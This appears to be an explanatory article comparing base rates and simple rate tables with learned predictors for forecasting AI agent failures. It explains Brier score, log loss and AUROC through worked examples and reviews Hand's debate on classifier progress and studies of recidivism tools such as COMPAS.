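# Base rates versus learned predictors of AI system failures

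## What a base rate is and how failure predictions are scored

A base rate is the share of past cases in a stated group that ended in the outcome of interest. For AI systems, that outcome is usually a failure, such as a coding agent leaving a bug unfixed, a chatbot giving a false answer, or a response breaking the developer's rules. If 275 of an agent's last 1,000 runs failed, the base rate of failure is 27.5%, and the simplest forecast for the next run is a 27.5% chance of failure. The alternative is a learned predictor, a model fitted to many features of past cases (the wording of the task, the length of the agent's messages, the errors in its logs) to score new ones.

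A learned predictor takes more work to build and is harder to check than a base rate, so it ought to predict better. Psychologists have asked for proof of this since at least the 1950s. Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, argued that a psychological test is worth using only if it leads to more correct decisions than the base rates alone would. Such comparisons are easy to misread. The base rate may win because it was calculated from a record of earlier attempts at the same task, which the learned predictor was not given. The result may also depend on the choice of score, since a predictor can rank cases well without improving the decision at hand.

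### Reference classes and rate tables

The group of past cases used to calculate a base rate is its reference class. Every case belongs to many such groups, and they rarely have the same failure rate. A run may have a 27.5% chance of failure as "a run by this agent" and an 80% chance as "a run by this agent on a hard task", and both figures can be accurate for their class. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hajek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that part of the problem disappears if we treat conditional probability as basic, because a run then has a failure probability only relative to a class. But Hajek concedes that forecasters still have the practical problem of choosing which class to rely on. A narrower class resembles the new case more closely but contains fewer cases, so its failure rate is less certain. A 30% rate has a standard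 error of about 2.6 percentage points when calculated from 300 runs and about 14 when calculated from ten.

A rate table gives a separate base rate for each of several reference classes. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) reports data that could form such a table. The data include several thousand runs of 17 models on LiveClawBench, a benchmark of agent tasks in ten domains whose makers had sorted the tasks into three tiers of difficulty. Runs failed at rates of 31.3%, 71.0% and 96.2% in the three tiers. The researchers also used much smaller groups, scoring each run by the failure rate of the same model's other runs of the same task. This amounts to a table of 2,269 rows with about three runs in each. They left each run out of its own row to avoid leakage, which occurs when a predictor receives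 information it would not have in real use. Otherwise, the run's outcome would have helped to predict itself.

### The ladder of complexity

Prediction methods differ by degrees, and "simple" can refer to several of them.

| Method | What it uses |
|---|---|
| Constant rate | One base rate for every case |
| Rate table | One base rate per group |
| Two-variable rule | Two measurements and a fixed formula |
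| Logistic regression | A weighted sum of features, squeezed into a probability between 0 and 1 |
| Tree ensembles and neural networks | Many features, with interactions that the fitting procedure finds for itself |

Many famous victories of simple prediction belong to the third or fourth row, well above a bare base rate. One comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book on clinical and statistical prediction. According to Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, experienced university counsellors predicted students' first-quarter grades from a good deal of information, while a clerk entered only high school rank and an aptitude test score into a regression equation fitted to an earlier sample of students. So the counsellors were competing against a fitted model, though a very small one. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective,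 Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, compare human judgment with any formal procedure, a category that includes both a large regression and a three-row table. Evidence that formulas beat experts is therefore of little use in judging whether tables match trained models.

A predictor's place on the ladder of complexity is also separate from the information it has. A gradient-boosted ensemble, which adds up many small decision trees, can be run-blind, meaning it may have the task's text but nothing from the current attempt. A plain table with a row for each task may hold the results of dozens of earlier attempts. If the table predicts failures better, the reason may be those records rather than its simplicity.

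### Scores for probabilities

Write y = 1 for a case that failed, y = 0 for one that did not, and f for the forecast probability of failure. The Brier score is the mean squared gap between the two over n cases:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (f − y)²

A lower Brier score is better, and 0 is perfect. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the score for weather forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). He summed the squared gaps between forecast and outcome for both classes, rain and no rain, so his figures are twice the modern ones. In his example, it rained on three of ten occasions. The forecaster scored 0.19, while forecasting a 30% chance of rain every time would have scored 0.42.

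That second number follows from a short calculation. Suppose a share p of cases fail and the forecast is always f. The failures contribute p(1 − f)² and the successes (1 − p)f², and the sum rearranges to

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The best constant forecast is therefore the base rate, and its Brier score is p(1 − p). In Brier's rain example, that gives 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, or 0.42 on his doubled scale. The extra term is the penalty for forecasting the wrong rate. A forecaster who used a historical rain frequency of 20% would have scored 0.44 on the doubled scale, only slightly worse.

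Log loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened:

Log loss = −(1/n) Σ [y ln f + (1 − y) ln(1 − f)]

Log loss differs from the Brier score mainly in how heavily it penalizes confident mistakes. If a run fails after a forecast of a 1% chance of failure, the squared error is 0.98 and the log loss is 4.6. If the forecast was 0.1%, they are 0.998 and 6.9. If the forecast was zero, the log loss is infinite. This is a problem for rate tables, which forecast zero for any row with no failures so far, so analysts usually raise those rates slightly.

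The Brier score and log loss are both strictly proper, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the probability she believes (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*). They differ in how they weigh decisions. Suppose someone acts on a warning once the probability of failure passes a threshold, which depends on how bad a missed failure would be compared with a false alarm. Gneiting and Raftery, following earlier work, show that the Brier score amounts to an average of the losses from such decisions over all thresholds, with equal weight. Log loss gives a threshold q the weight 1/(q(1 − q)), so a threshold of 1% counts about 25 times as much as one of 50%. This makes log loss more relevant where a 1% risk is enough to call for action.

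A skill score expresses the gain over a stated baseline. For scores where 0 is perfect, it is

Skill = 1 − (score of the predictor) / (score of the baseline)

A skill score of 1 means a perfect forecast, 0 means no better than the baseline, and a negative score means worse. Raw scores can mislead without a baseline, as Gneiting and Raftery warn, because some sets of cases are harder to predict than others. On tasks that fail 5% of the time, always forecasting a 5% chance of failure shows no skill but gets a Brier score of 0.0475. An excellent predictor may score much worse than that on tasks that fail half the time.

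Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies: of the runs with a forecast of 30%, about 30% should fail. Brier checked this on 85 rain forecasts and found the forecaster too ready to predict rain, since it rained on only half of the occasions to which he had given 80% or more. Kolassa, in *The Brier score and its decomposition*, sets out how the score splits into three parts when forecasts take only a few values, as they do in a rate table:

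Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the penalty for poor calibration. Resolution measures how far the observed rates in the groups lie from the overall rate. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the base rate, and no forecaster can change it. A constant forecast at the base rate is perfectly calibrated but has zero resolution, so good calibration alone doesn't show that a forecaster can distinguish likely failures from unlikely ones.

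AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, ignores the probabilities and looks only at the ranking. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explain it through pairs. Take every pair of one failure and one success, score 1 if the failure has the higher risk score, ½ for a tie and 0 otherwise, and average:

AUROC = (pairs in the right order + ½ × tied pairs) / (all pairs)

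A constant forecast ties every pair of a failure and a non-failure, so its AUROC is 0.5 whatever the base rate. Multiplying every forecast by the same positive number leaves AUROC unchanged, so AUROC does not measure calibration.

### A worked example: 1,000 agent runs

Suppose an agent has made 1,000 runs on tasks of three kinds.

| Task type | Runs | Failure rate | Failures | Successes | Brier score within the row |
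|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 500 | 5% | 25 | 475 | 0.0475 |
| Medium | 300 | 30% | 90 | 210 | 0.21 |
| Hard | 200 | 80% | 160 | 40 | 0.16 |
| All | 1,000 | 27.5% | 275 | 725 | |

The constant forecast of 0.275 has a Brier score of 0.275 × 0.725 = 0.199. The three-row table gives every run in a row the same forecast, that row's failure rate. Its Brier score is therefore the weighted average of the last column, 0.5 × 0.0475 + 0.3 × 0.21 + 0.2 × 0.16 = 0.119. The skill over the constant forecast is 1 − 0.119/0.199, or about 40%. Log loss falls from 0.588 to 0.383, a skill of about 35%.

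AUROC compares each of the 275 failures with each of the 725 successes, which gives 275 × 725 = 199,375 pairs. Hard failures rank above easy and medium successes, which puts 160 × 685 = 109,600 pairs in the right order. Medium failures rank above easy successes, which adds another 90 × 475 = 42,750. The 37,175 pairs from the same row are ties, and each counts as half. The AUROC is (152,350 + 18,587.5)/199,375 = 0.857.

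The table does not show which of the 200 hard runs will fail. The AUROC of 0.857 would look respectable for a trained monitor, but here it comes from three numbers and a difficulty label. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues got a similar result on LiveClawBench, with an AUROC of 0.826 from difficulty tier and domain alone. An AUROC pooled over many tasks can be high even when a predictor cannot separate failed from successful runs of the same task.

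So a learned predictor has to beat the table, and beating the constant proves little. For example, a predictor with a Brier score of 0.110 on these runs would have a skill of 45% against the constant but only 7% against the table. That 7% may still be worth having.

In the same example, halving every rate in the table, to 2.5%, 15% and 40%, leaves the AUROC at 0.857 but worsens the Brier score from 0.119 to 0.158. The change doesn't matter to a team that only wants to know which tasks to check first, but a team that budgets for the expected number of failures would plan for about 138 and have 275.

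In the LiveClawBench data, predicting failure from the failure rate of a model's other runs on the same task gave an AUROC of 0.894 and a Brier score of 0.103. Adding features of the current run raised the AUROC to 0.923 but left the Brier score at 0.103. The extra features therefore helped rank runs by their risk of failure but did not make the predicted probabilities more accurate overall.

A model can rank cases better and still lead to worse decisions. *Good practice in retail credit scorecard assessment* (Hand, 2004) describes a hypothetical lender that accepts every applicant above a fixed score, in a population where 10% would default. Changing the distribution of the defaulters' scores nearly doubles the Gini coefficient (2 × AUROC − 1, so chance is 0) among accepted applicants, from 0.32 to 0.63, but also raises their default rate from 4.7% to 5.3%. The lender's losses depend on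 which applicants score above the cut-off, while the Gini coefficient also depends on how applicants who get the same loan are ranked against each other.

### Why accuracy misleads when failures are rare

Accuracy, the share of yes-or-no predictions that are correct, is the most familiar score but is poorly suited to failure predictions. The standard example is from 1884, when J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of his tornado forecasts. According to the counts reconstructed in *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996), 96.6% of his 2,803 forecasts were correct. Within two months, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been correct 98.2% of the time.

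Finley's forecasts did have skill, however. Tornadoes followed 28 of his 100 warnings, against a base rate of 1.8%, and he caught more than half of the 51 tornadoes that occurred. The AUROC of his yes-or-no calls was 0.76. If we convert those calls to probabilities, 28% after a warning and 0.9% otherwise, their Brier skill relative to always forecasting the base rate is about 14%. Always forecasting no tornado still scored higher on accuracy, because accuracy counts a missed tornado and a false alarm as equal mistakes, and Finley had 72 false alarms.

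Modern data can produce the same illusion. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt to predict how widely social media posts spread. A model that predicts whether a post will get at least ten re-posts can be nearly 100% accurate, since few posts do. Predicting the number of re-posts from the same data gives an R² of about 35%. R² is a skill score that uses the average as its baseline, so knowing only that most posts get few re-posts does not raise it.

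The Brier score can also mislead when failures are rare. If one output in a hundred is bad, forecasting a 1% chance of failure every time scores 0.0099, close to the perfect score of 0, but has no skill relative to the base rate. Even a good detector can raise mostly false alarms when failures are this rare.

### Tasks, outputs and deployments

People who forecast AI failures may have any of three things in view, and each calls for its own reference class.

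A task-level prediction estimates how likely an agent is to complete a given task. The natural reference class is earlier attempts at that task or similar ones. One model's attempts can give a quite different rate from attempts across models. The estimate helps users decide which model to use, or whether to attempt the task. It does not settle whether to stop a run already under way, which Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues point out requires evidence that distinguishes one attempt at a task from another.

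When predicting whether a particular answer is wrong, we can use as the base rate the error rate among the same system's earlier answers to the same kind of request. If 4% of a model's medical answers contain an error, then 4% is a sound forecast for each answer, but it doesn't help choose which ones a doctor should review because it is the same for all of them. Separate base rates for narrower kinds of request might help, as might a detector that has access to the answer.

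For a deployment, the forecast is a rate across all use, such as how often the new model will fail next month. The closest reference class is the record of earlier models on similar traffic, and the simplest forecast is the previous-rate baseline, which assumes the new model will fail at the same rate as the preceding one. Benchmark rates are a poor substitute unless users bring the same mix of tasks. Suppose the agent in the worked example is deployed and its users bring 80% easy tasks, 15% medium and 5% hard. If its failure rate at each difficulty level stays the same, it will fail 12.5% of the time, less than half the constant forecast. The three-row table would give the correct rate if the new mix were known.

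## Theory: why a small table can match a complex model

A complex model can fit past cases far more closely than a rate table can, yet its advantage on new cases is often small. The best-known explanation is in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (2006), by the statistician David Hand, which is about classifiers, rules that sort cases into classes such as good and bad loans. Hand argued that simple classifiers capture most of what can be predicted. More elaborate ones do slightly better in tests, but that gain often disappears in use because the real problem differs from the one in the test.

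### Diminishing returns

Hand starts with a regression in which all the predictors are equally good. Each has correlation τ with the outcome and ρ with every other predictor. His formula for the share of variance that d predictors explain simplifies to

dτ² / (1 + (d − 1)ρ)

If each predictor's correlation with the outcome (τ) and with every other predictor (ρ) is 0.5, the first predictor explains 25% of the variance, the second adds 8 percentage points and the third adds 4. Ten predictors explain 45%, and adding more can never bring the total above 50%, because the later ones mostly repeat information from the earlier ones. Hand says the gains usually shrink faster with real data because analysts put the best predictors in first.

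He then took ten data sets at random from a collection of published comparisons. On each one he compared the error rates of three methods: always guessing the most common class, linear discriminant analysis (a weighted sum of the variables with a cut-off, which dates from 1936), and the most accurate method he could find in the literature. The linear method achieved between 85% and 100% of the best method's improvement over guessing, and more than 90% on seven of the ten data sets. On the Segmentation data set, guessing was wrong 76% of the time, the linear method 8.3% and the best method 1.4%.

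The linear method is a small fitted model, like the clerk's regression equation in Meehl's book. Guessing the most common class, which is all a single base rate allows, did much worse on every data set.

### Equal weights and single variables

Even the weights in a linear model may not matter much. Accuracy changes little near the best weights, which researchers call the flat-maximum effect. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) gives an example in which X and Y are uncorrelated and have the same spread. The sums X + 2Y and 2X + Y still have a correlation of 0.80. When the variables correlate, the sums agree more closely. Hand shows that if standardized variables have nonnegative weights that add up to one, the correlation between their weighted sum and their plain average is at least the smallest row average in the variables' correlation matrix. For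 ten variables that all correlate at 0.8, this lower limit is 0.82.

Dawes, a psychologist, called a linear model "improper" if its weights were not fitted to the outcome. He and a colleague standardized the variables from several earlier studies, gave each the sign they expected, and weighted them all equally. The table compares the results with those of regression on cases not used to fit the regression.

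| Outcome | Cases | Predictors | Correlation, equal weights | Correlation, regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of neurosis or psychosis | 861 | 11 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' first-year grades | 90 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | 111 | 3 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Regression clearly outperformed equal weights on the psychiatric patients, where it had 78 cases per predictor. Dawes's rule of thumb is that fitted weights need 15 to 20 cases per predictor before they beat equal ones. Even random weights with the right signs gave average correlations of 0.30, 0.51 and 0.39 in these three studies. Equal weighting still requires someone to choose relevant variables and know whether each one raises or lowers the prediction.

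The same effect appears when people combine several forecasts into one, where equal weights are often hard to beat, according to *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024). Estimation error may be part of the reason. *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* (2025) shows that tighter limits on the estimated weights lower an upper bound on the combined forecast's squared error.

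Holte (1993), in *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets*, tested rules that use a single variable. His program, 1R, divides a variable's values into groups and predicts the most common class in each group. It does this for every variable and keeps the rule that makes the fewest errors on the training data. That rule is close to a rate table, but with a class in each row instead of a rate. On 16 standard data sets, 1R was on average 5.7 percentage points less accurate than C4, a leading program for building decision trees. Without the two worst cases, which involved chess positions and soybean diseases, the gap was 3.1 points. On the chess data, 1R was right 67.6% of the time and C4 99.2%.

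*In Defense of C4.5*, a reply to Holte, argues that the small accuracy gap between 1R and C4 matters. On the thyroid-disease data, for example, 1R was right 97.2% of the time and C4 99.1%, so 1R made about three times as many errors. On two other medical data sets, 1R did slightly worse than always guessing the most common class.

### The cost of small cells

A table can lose to a constant forecast because each of its rows is an estimate. If the true failure rate in a row is p and the table has n past cases to estimate it from, the estimate has a standard error of

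√(p(1 − p)/n)

The Brier score's penalty for forecasting the wrong rate, (f − p)², is on average the square of this standard error, so the expected score of the row on new cases is

p(1 − p) + p(1 − p)/n

The second term is the error added by estimating the rate. For a row with a true rate of 30%, it is 0.0007 with 300 past cases and 0.021 with 10.

The worked example grouped 1,000 agent runs into three rows, for easy, medium and hard tasks. We could split those rows further by something unrelated to failure, such as the last digits of a run's ID number.

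| Table | Past runs per row | Expected Brier score on new runs |
|---|---|---|
| One row (constant forecast) | 1,000 | 0.200 |
| Three rows | 200 to 500 | 0.119 |
| 100 rows | 10 | 0.131 |
| 250 rows | 4 | 0.148 |
| 1,000 rows | 1 | 0.238 |

With one run per row, the table simply forecasts whatever happened last time, and the constant forecast beats it.

Splitting a row by a relevant feature can improve predictions. Suppose the two halves are equal in size and have true failure rates d above and d below the row's rate. The split lowers the Brier score by about d² but adds about p(1 − p)/n in estimation error, so it helps if d is larger than the standard error of the undivided row. For 300 runs with a failure rate of 30%, a d of 2.6 percentage points is enough. For 20 runs, the halves would need true rates of roughly 20% and 40%. The LiveClawBench table had only about three runs per row and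 still predicted well, presumably because failure rates differed so much between tasks.

Shrinkage is a compromise between using a row's own rate and ignoring it:

f = (n × row's rate + k × overall rate) / (n + k)

This amounts to adding k imaginary cases that fail at the overall rate. The best k is the average of p(1 − p) across the rows divided by the variance of their true rates. Suppose the medium tasks fail 30% of the time on average, and their true rates have a standard deviation of 10 points. Then k is 0.20/0.01, or 20. With ten runs of each task, the expected squared error is 0.020 if we forecast each task's observed rate, 0.010 if we forecast 30% for every task, and 0.007 if we use shrinkage. With 100 runs of each task, the observed rate has an error of only 0.002, and shrinkage improves on it only slightly.

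The overall rate has to come from a suitable group. If a hard task failed in eight of ten runs, shrinking its failure rate with the same k towards the 27.5% rate of all 1,000 runs would pull the forecast down to 45%.

Shrinkage also prevents forecasts of exactly zero. If none of ten runs failed, the observed failure rate is zero and so is the standard error calculated from it, even though ten runs are too few to rule out failure. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that the usual methods give error bars that are far too small for language-model tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. They recommend Bayesian methods, among others.

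Learned predictors have the same problem because they also estimate many quantities from limited data. Most have a regularization setting that limits how closely the model fits the training data, much as k does in a table.

### Noise that limits every predictor

More data reduces estimation error, but it does not reduce p(1 − p). If medium tasks fail 30% of the time and a predictor's inputs do not distinguish one such run from another, the best possible Brier score on them is 0.21. This limit applies to both neural networks and tables. However, it depends on the information available. The agent's error messages may distinguish two runs that a run-blind predictor treats as identical.

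When much of the outcome is noise, simple and complex models tend to perform about equally well. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) describes an attempt to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York from dispatchers' notes and electrical records dating back to the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression, and the simpler model let engineers spot errors in the data.

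*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposes a reason why simple models can match complex ones when labels are noisy. Noise makes a model's measured error more variable, so a flexible model is more likely to do well in training and badly on new cases. Analysts who test for this problem then choose simpler models. In four real data sets, adding noise to the labels reduced the best depth for a decision tree. The paper also argues that noisy data sets tend to have many different models with nearly the same error, which makes it more likely that one of them is simple.

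Rudin uses "simple" broadly to include any model that fits on an index card, such as a carefully optimized decision tree, and considers plain linear models too simple for many problems.

### When the test differs from the use

The calculations above assume that new cases resemble old ones. Hand's second argument is that they often do not, and that a model's fine details go out of date first. He had records of 92,258 customers who took out two-year personal loans from a major British bank between 1993 and 1997, of whom 8.86% were bad risks. Using 17 variables, he fitted a linear discriminant and a decision tree to 2,500 of the first 5,000 customers and applied both to later ones. The tree had the lower cost-weighted error at first, but its lead had faded by about the 40,000th customer. That is roughly when the bank could have started using either model, because it had to wait two years to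 learn the outcomes of the loans used to fit them.

This evidence comes from one bank and one pair of models, and Hand shows smoothed curves without error bars. But delays of this kind are normal in lending. Gayler (2006), a credit-scoring consultant, says in *Comment* that the oldest data behind a model are commonly three years old when the lender starts using it, and that the lender may then use it for another three years. He suggests fitting a linear model first and then a tree to its errors, so that most of the prediction comes from the linear model, which is more stable.

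More recent studies of drift give mixed support for the smaller model. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) reports that plain neural networks held up fairly well as data changed over time, while methods that look up similar past cases got markedly worse. In *TabReD* (2024), error rose under drift in insurance and housing data but fell in one set of credit data. A stable model may also be a poor one. Among the clinical models in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026), the one that lost the least over eight years, 1.77%, also had the lowest worst-case AUROC, 0.731.

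Hand lists other mismatches. One comes from selection. A bank learns the outcome only for the applicants it accepted, so its records do not represent everyone who applies. Labels may also be wrong. If 5% of the cases in each class have the wrong label, a case with a true 2% chance of failure will appear to have a 6.8% chance. This makes no difference to someone who acts when failure is more likely than not, but someone who acts when the chance exceeds 5% will raise a false alarm. The definition of failure can change too. Lenders often count a loan as in default after three months of missed payments, and they could reasonably change that to four.

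Finally, analysts may fit a model by likelihood, compare it with others by error rate, and then use it where a missed failure does much more harm than a false alarm. Any of these mismatches can have a larger effect than the difference between two good models. The easiest problem to deal with is not knowing how harmful each type of error is. *Elaboration on Two Points* (Holte, 2006) plots each classifier's expected loss across every combination of error losses and class frequencies. On Japanese credit data, Holte's one-variable rule had the lower expected loss over part of the range, and a full decision tree did over the rest.

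### Objections and Hand's reply

Hand's critics agreed with much of this. Friedman (2006), in *Comment*, accepted that the newest gains are smaller than earlier ones, that researchers' tests often flatter their own methods, and that the field neglects drift, but he denied that progress had therefore been slight. He read the ten data sets differently, pointing out that the linear method made at least 45% more errors than the best method on more than half of them, and nearly six times as many on Segmentation. He wrote that if a machine that reads zip codes makes twice as many errors, handling the misdirected mail costs the post office twice as much.

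Friedman also objected to using error rate as the measure. To get the lowest error rate, a classifier only has to identify the most likely class, so better probability estimates may not lower it. Better estimates could still improve the ranking of cases or the Brier score, which matter more when predicting failures. Hand's comparison may therefore understate what complex models add.

Friedman's answer to drift was to regularize more heavily. Modern methods can be adjusted to give anything from a constant prediction to a very detailed one, while an older method has a fixed degree of simplicity that may be wrong for the problem. The older method may even be too complex. Ordinary logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis, for example, fail completely when there are more variables than cases, as in much of bioinformatics.

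Stine (2006), in a separate *Comment*, showed that adding variables need not bring diminishing returns. In his made-up example, a regression explains 3% of the variance with one variable, 11% with two, 24% with three and 100% with all four, because the variables' errors cancel out when added together. Stine admits that his example is artificial, but Hand's is too. He also gave a real example, a bankruptcy model that predicted much worse without interactions (effects of one variable that depend on another).

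Stine's own experience supports Hand's point about drift, though. He helped build a model to predict which job applicants would succeed, and it took two years to find out who had. By then the economy and the applicants had changed, and the company had redesigned its application form around the model's key questions. The model's results were disappointing, but Stine doubted that any other model would have predicted well after these changes.

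Hand (2006), in *Rejoinder*, agreed that the ratio of errors can be the right measure when conditions are stable, as with zip codes. Where conditions are less stable, he would put little trust in a drop from 0.001 to 0.0001, because a slight shift in the cases could outweigh it. He also conceded that if he gave an example in which drift made a simple model win, someone could build a more complex model that allowed for the drift and did better. He claimed that simple models are better when analysts use standard tools and do not know how their problem differs from the textbook one. This advice is sensible but hard to test, because any success of a complex model can be explained by saying the analyst knew enough about the problem. Hand added that new informative variables usually improve predictions more than a better algorithm does.

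### Where complexity should win

The same theory predicts that a learned predictor will do better in some conditions, most obviously when it has plenty of data, because estimation errors are then small. Some of that data can come from other problems. *Beyond IID* (2026) compares 11 models, from linear regression to large neural networks, on 142 data sets. Neural networks already trained on other tables did best on small data sets, including those with 100 to 1,000 training rows. Above 100,000 rows, tree ensembles and neural networks trained from scratch did better than these pretrained networks. Some of the researchers had developed models in the comparison, which is a reason for caution by both Hand's and Friedman's standards.

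Complex models also have an advantage when variables interact strongly. In Holte's 2006 figures, the first question in a decision tree raised accuracy by an average of 16.6 points across 15 data sets, and a second level of questions added only 5.4. But the second level added more than the first on four of the data sets, including the chess data, where the gains were 13.9 and then 20.8 points. A rate table can represent interactions if it has a row for every combination of values, but ten yes-or-no variables make 1,024 rows, so a sample of 1,000 runs would average about one run per row. A tree can use fewer groups by splitting the data only where a split seems to help.

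The finer details of a model can stay true when conditions are stable, which Friedman expected more in science and engineering than in finance or consumer behavior. Stability matters across groups as well as over time. In *Beyond IID*, the pretrained networks lost their lead when the test cases came from groups missing from the training data, such as a new hospital or country. Splitting two such data sets at random instead drastically changed the ranking of the models.

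Complex models have their clearest advantage with rich inputs such as images and text, where sorting cases into a few groups would lose the relevant information. Rudin attributes the success of neural networks on such inputs to a lack of noise, because the correct label for a picture of a chair is always "chair". But rich input is not enough if the outcome remains uncertain. For example, a coding task's description may be several pages long and still not determine whether an agent will fail at the task.

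## Re-analysed records: predicting reoffending

Parole boards were among the first to predict failure from a rate table. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess took 21 facts about each of 3,000 men paroled in Illinois from their records, such as the man's offense and work record. A man scored one point for every fact that went with a below-average rate of parole violation. Burgess then calculated the violation rate for each range of scores, so that a board could look up the rate for a new applicant. Every fact counted equally, as in Dawes's improper linear models, so Burgess only had to estimate whether each fact went with more or fewer violations, and the rates in the final table.

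Many American courts now use commercial software to predict reoffending. Researchers can check the software's predictions against court records, which show a defendant's age, past offenses and later arrests. They can also fit a much smaller model to the same records and compare the two.

### COMPAS and the two-variable model

The best-known of these programs is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions). According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, it uses answers to 137 questions, including whether a defendant's parents were ever in jail and how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs. It scores defendants from 1 to 10, where 5 to 7 means medium risk and 8 or more means high risk. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica published the scores and records of 7,214 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and argued that COMPAS was biased against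 Black people.

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, used these records to test whether COMPAS predicts reoffending better than untrained people do. They picked 1,000 of the defendants at random and recruited 400 participants online. Each participant read short descriptions of 50 defendants and predicted whether each one would reoffend within two years. The descriptions gave the defendant's sex, age, current charge and numbers of adult and juvenile offenses. After each prediction, participants learned whether they were right.

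Individual participants were right 62% of the time on average. Twenty participants assessed each defendant, and their majority vote was right for 67.0% of defendants, against 65.2% for COMPAS (counting a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending). A second set of participants, who also learned the defendant's race, reached 66.5%. Predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been right 52% of the time.

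Dressel and Farid also fitted a logistic regression to the seven features the participants had seen. Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* reports that it was right 66.6% of the time, against 65.4% for COMPAS. They fitted another regression using only age and the total number of previous convictions, and it matched COMPAS in both accuracy and pattern of errors by race.

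The majority vote and COMPAS were about equally accurate but agreed on only 69.2% of the 1,000 defendants, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). Together with their accuracy rates, this means both were right about roughly 51% of defendants and both were wrong about 18%. For the remaining 31%, the prediction would depend on which method the court used.

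Many accounts say the study compared two variables with 137, but equivant, the company that sells COMPAS, disputes this in its *Official Response to Science Advances*. It says that most of the 137 answers concern a defendant's needs, such as treatment, and that the risk score has only six inputs. If so, the study compared two inputs with six and provides little evidence about what the other answers could add.

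The company also suspected overfitting, because Dressel and Farid had probably developed and tested their model on the same dataset. Overfitting is unlikely to matter much for a two-variable model with thousands of cases. But their model was fitted to data on Broward County defendants, and COMPAS was not. That local information may explain some of the model's success, and only a test in another county could show how much.

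### Error rates by race

According to Pacific Standard's *Does Big Data Belong in Courtrooms?*, both the participants and COMPAS wrongly predicted reoffending for close to 40% of Black defendants who did not reoffend, compared with under 30% of white defendants who did not reoffend.

Differences in base rates can produce this pattern on their own. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016) derives the relation

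FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is a group's base rate of reoffending. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags, and FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom it misses. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend. Suppose a tool has a PPV of 63% and an FNR of 35% in two groups. Its false positive rate is then 38% in a group where half reoffend and 25% in a group where 40% do. When base rates differ, a tool whose flags are equally reliable in both groups must therefore have unequal false positive rates or unequal false negative rates, however many variables it uses.

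### Rule lists

A logistic regression still needs a calculator. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, looked for models that a person could apply by reading down a page. Their program, CORELS, searches for the list of if-then rules that has the lowest error on the training data plus a fixed penalty for each rule, and it proves that no better list exists among the rules it was given. With the penalty they used for Broward County, a rule had to correct at least 0.5% of the training cases, or about 31 people, to earn its place. This is one of the lists it found:

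1. If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict reoffending.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offenses, predict reoffending.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offenses, predict reoffending.
4. Otherwise, predict no reoffending.

The list is a small table with a class in each row, like the ones Holte's 1R program produces, except that it combines three variables. Angelino and colleagues split 6,907 records into ten parts and tested the lists on each part after fitting them to the other nine. The lists were right 66.5% of the time on average and COMPAS 66.0%. When the program could use only age and prior offenses, it found the same list all ten times, and that list was again about as accurate as COMPAS. The program could also have used race, but none of the best lists did. Their errors by race were still close to those of COMPAS.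 Angelino and colleagues point out that Black defendants in these records tend to be younger and have more prior offenses, 4.4 on average against 2.6.

They also ran eight other algorithms on the data, including random forests and support vector machines, and found no statistically significant differences in accuracy. This is good evidence against a large gap, but a small one could easily have been missed. Each test part had about 690 people, so chance alone moves an accuracy of 66.5% by about 1.8 percentage points from one part to the next. The algorithms also had nearly the same few facts about each defendant, mainly age, sex and criminal history. This left a complex model little extra information to use, and the flat-maximum effect would lead us to expect similar results.

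Predictors with similar accuracy may still differ in how well calibrated their probabilities are. Bansak (2018), in *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?*, used Dressel and Farid's data and treated the share of the 20 participants who predicted reoffending as a probability. These crowd forecasts were overconfident, with too many close to 0 or 1. Logistic regression on the seven features was better calibrated, and boosted trees were slightly better still, but the gap between the two models was much smaller than the gap between either model and the crowd.

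### When people do worse than the tools

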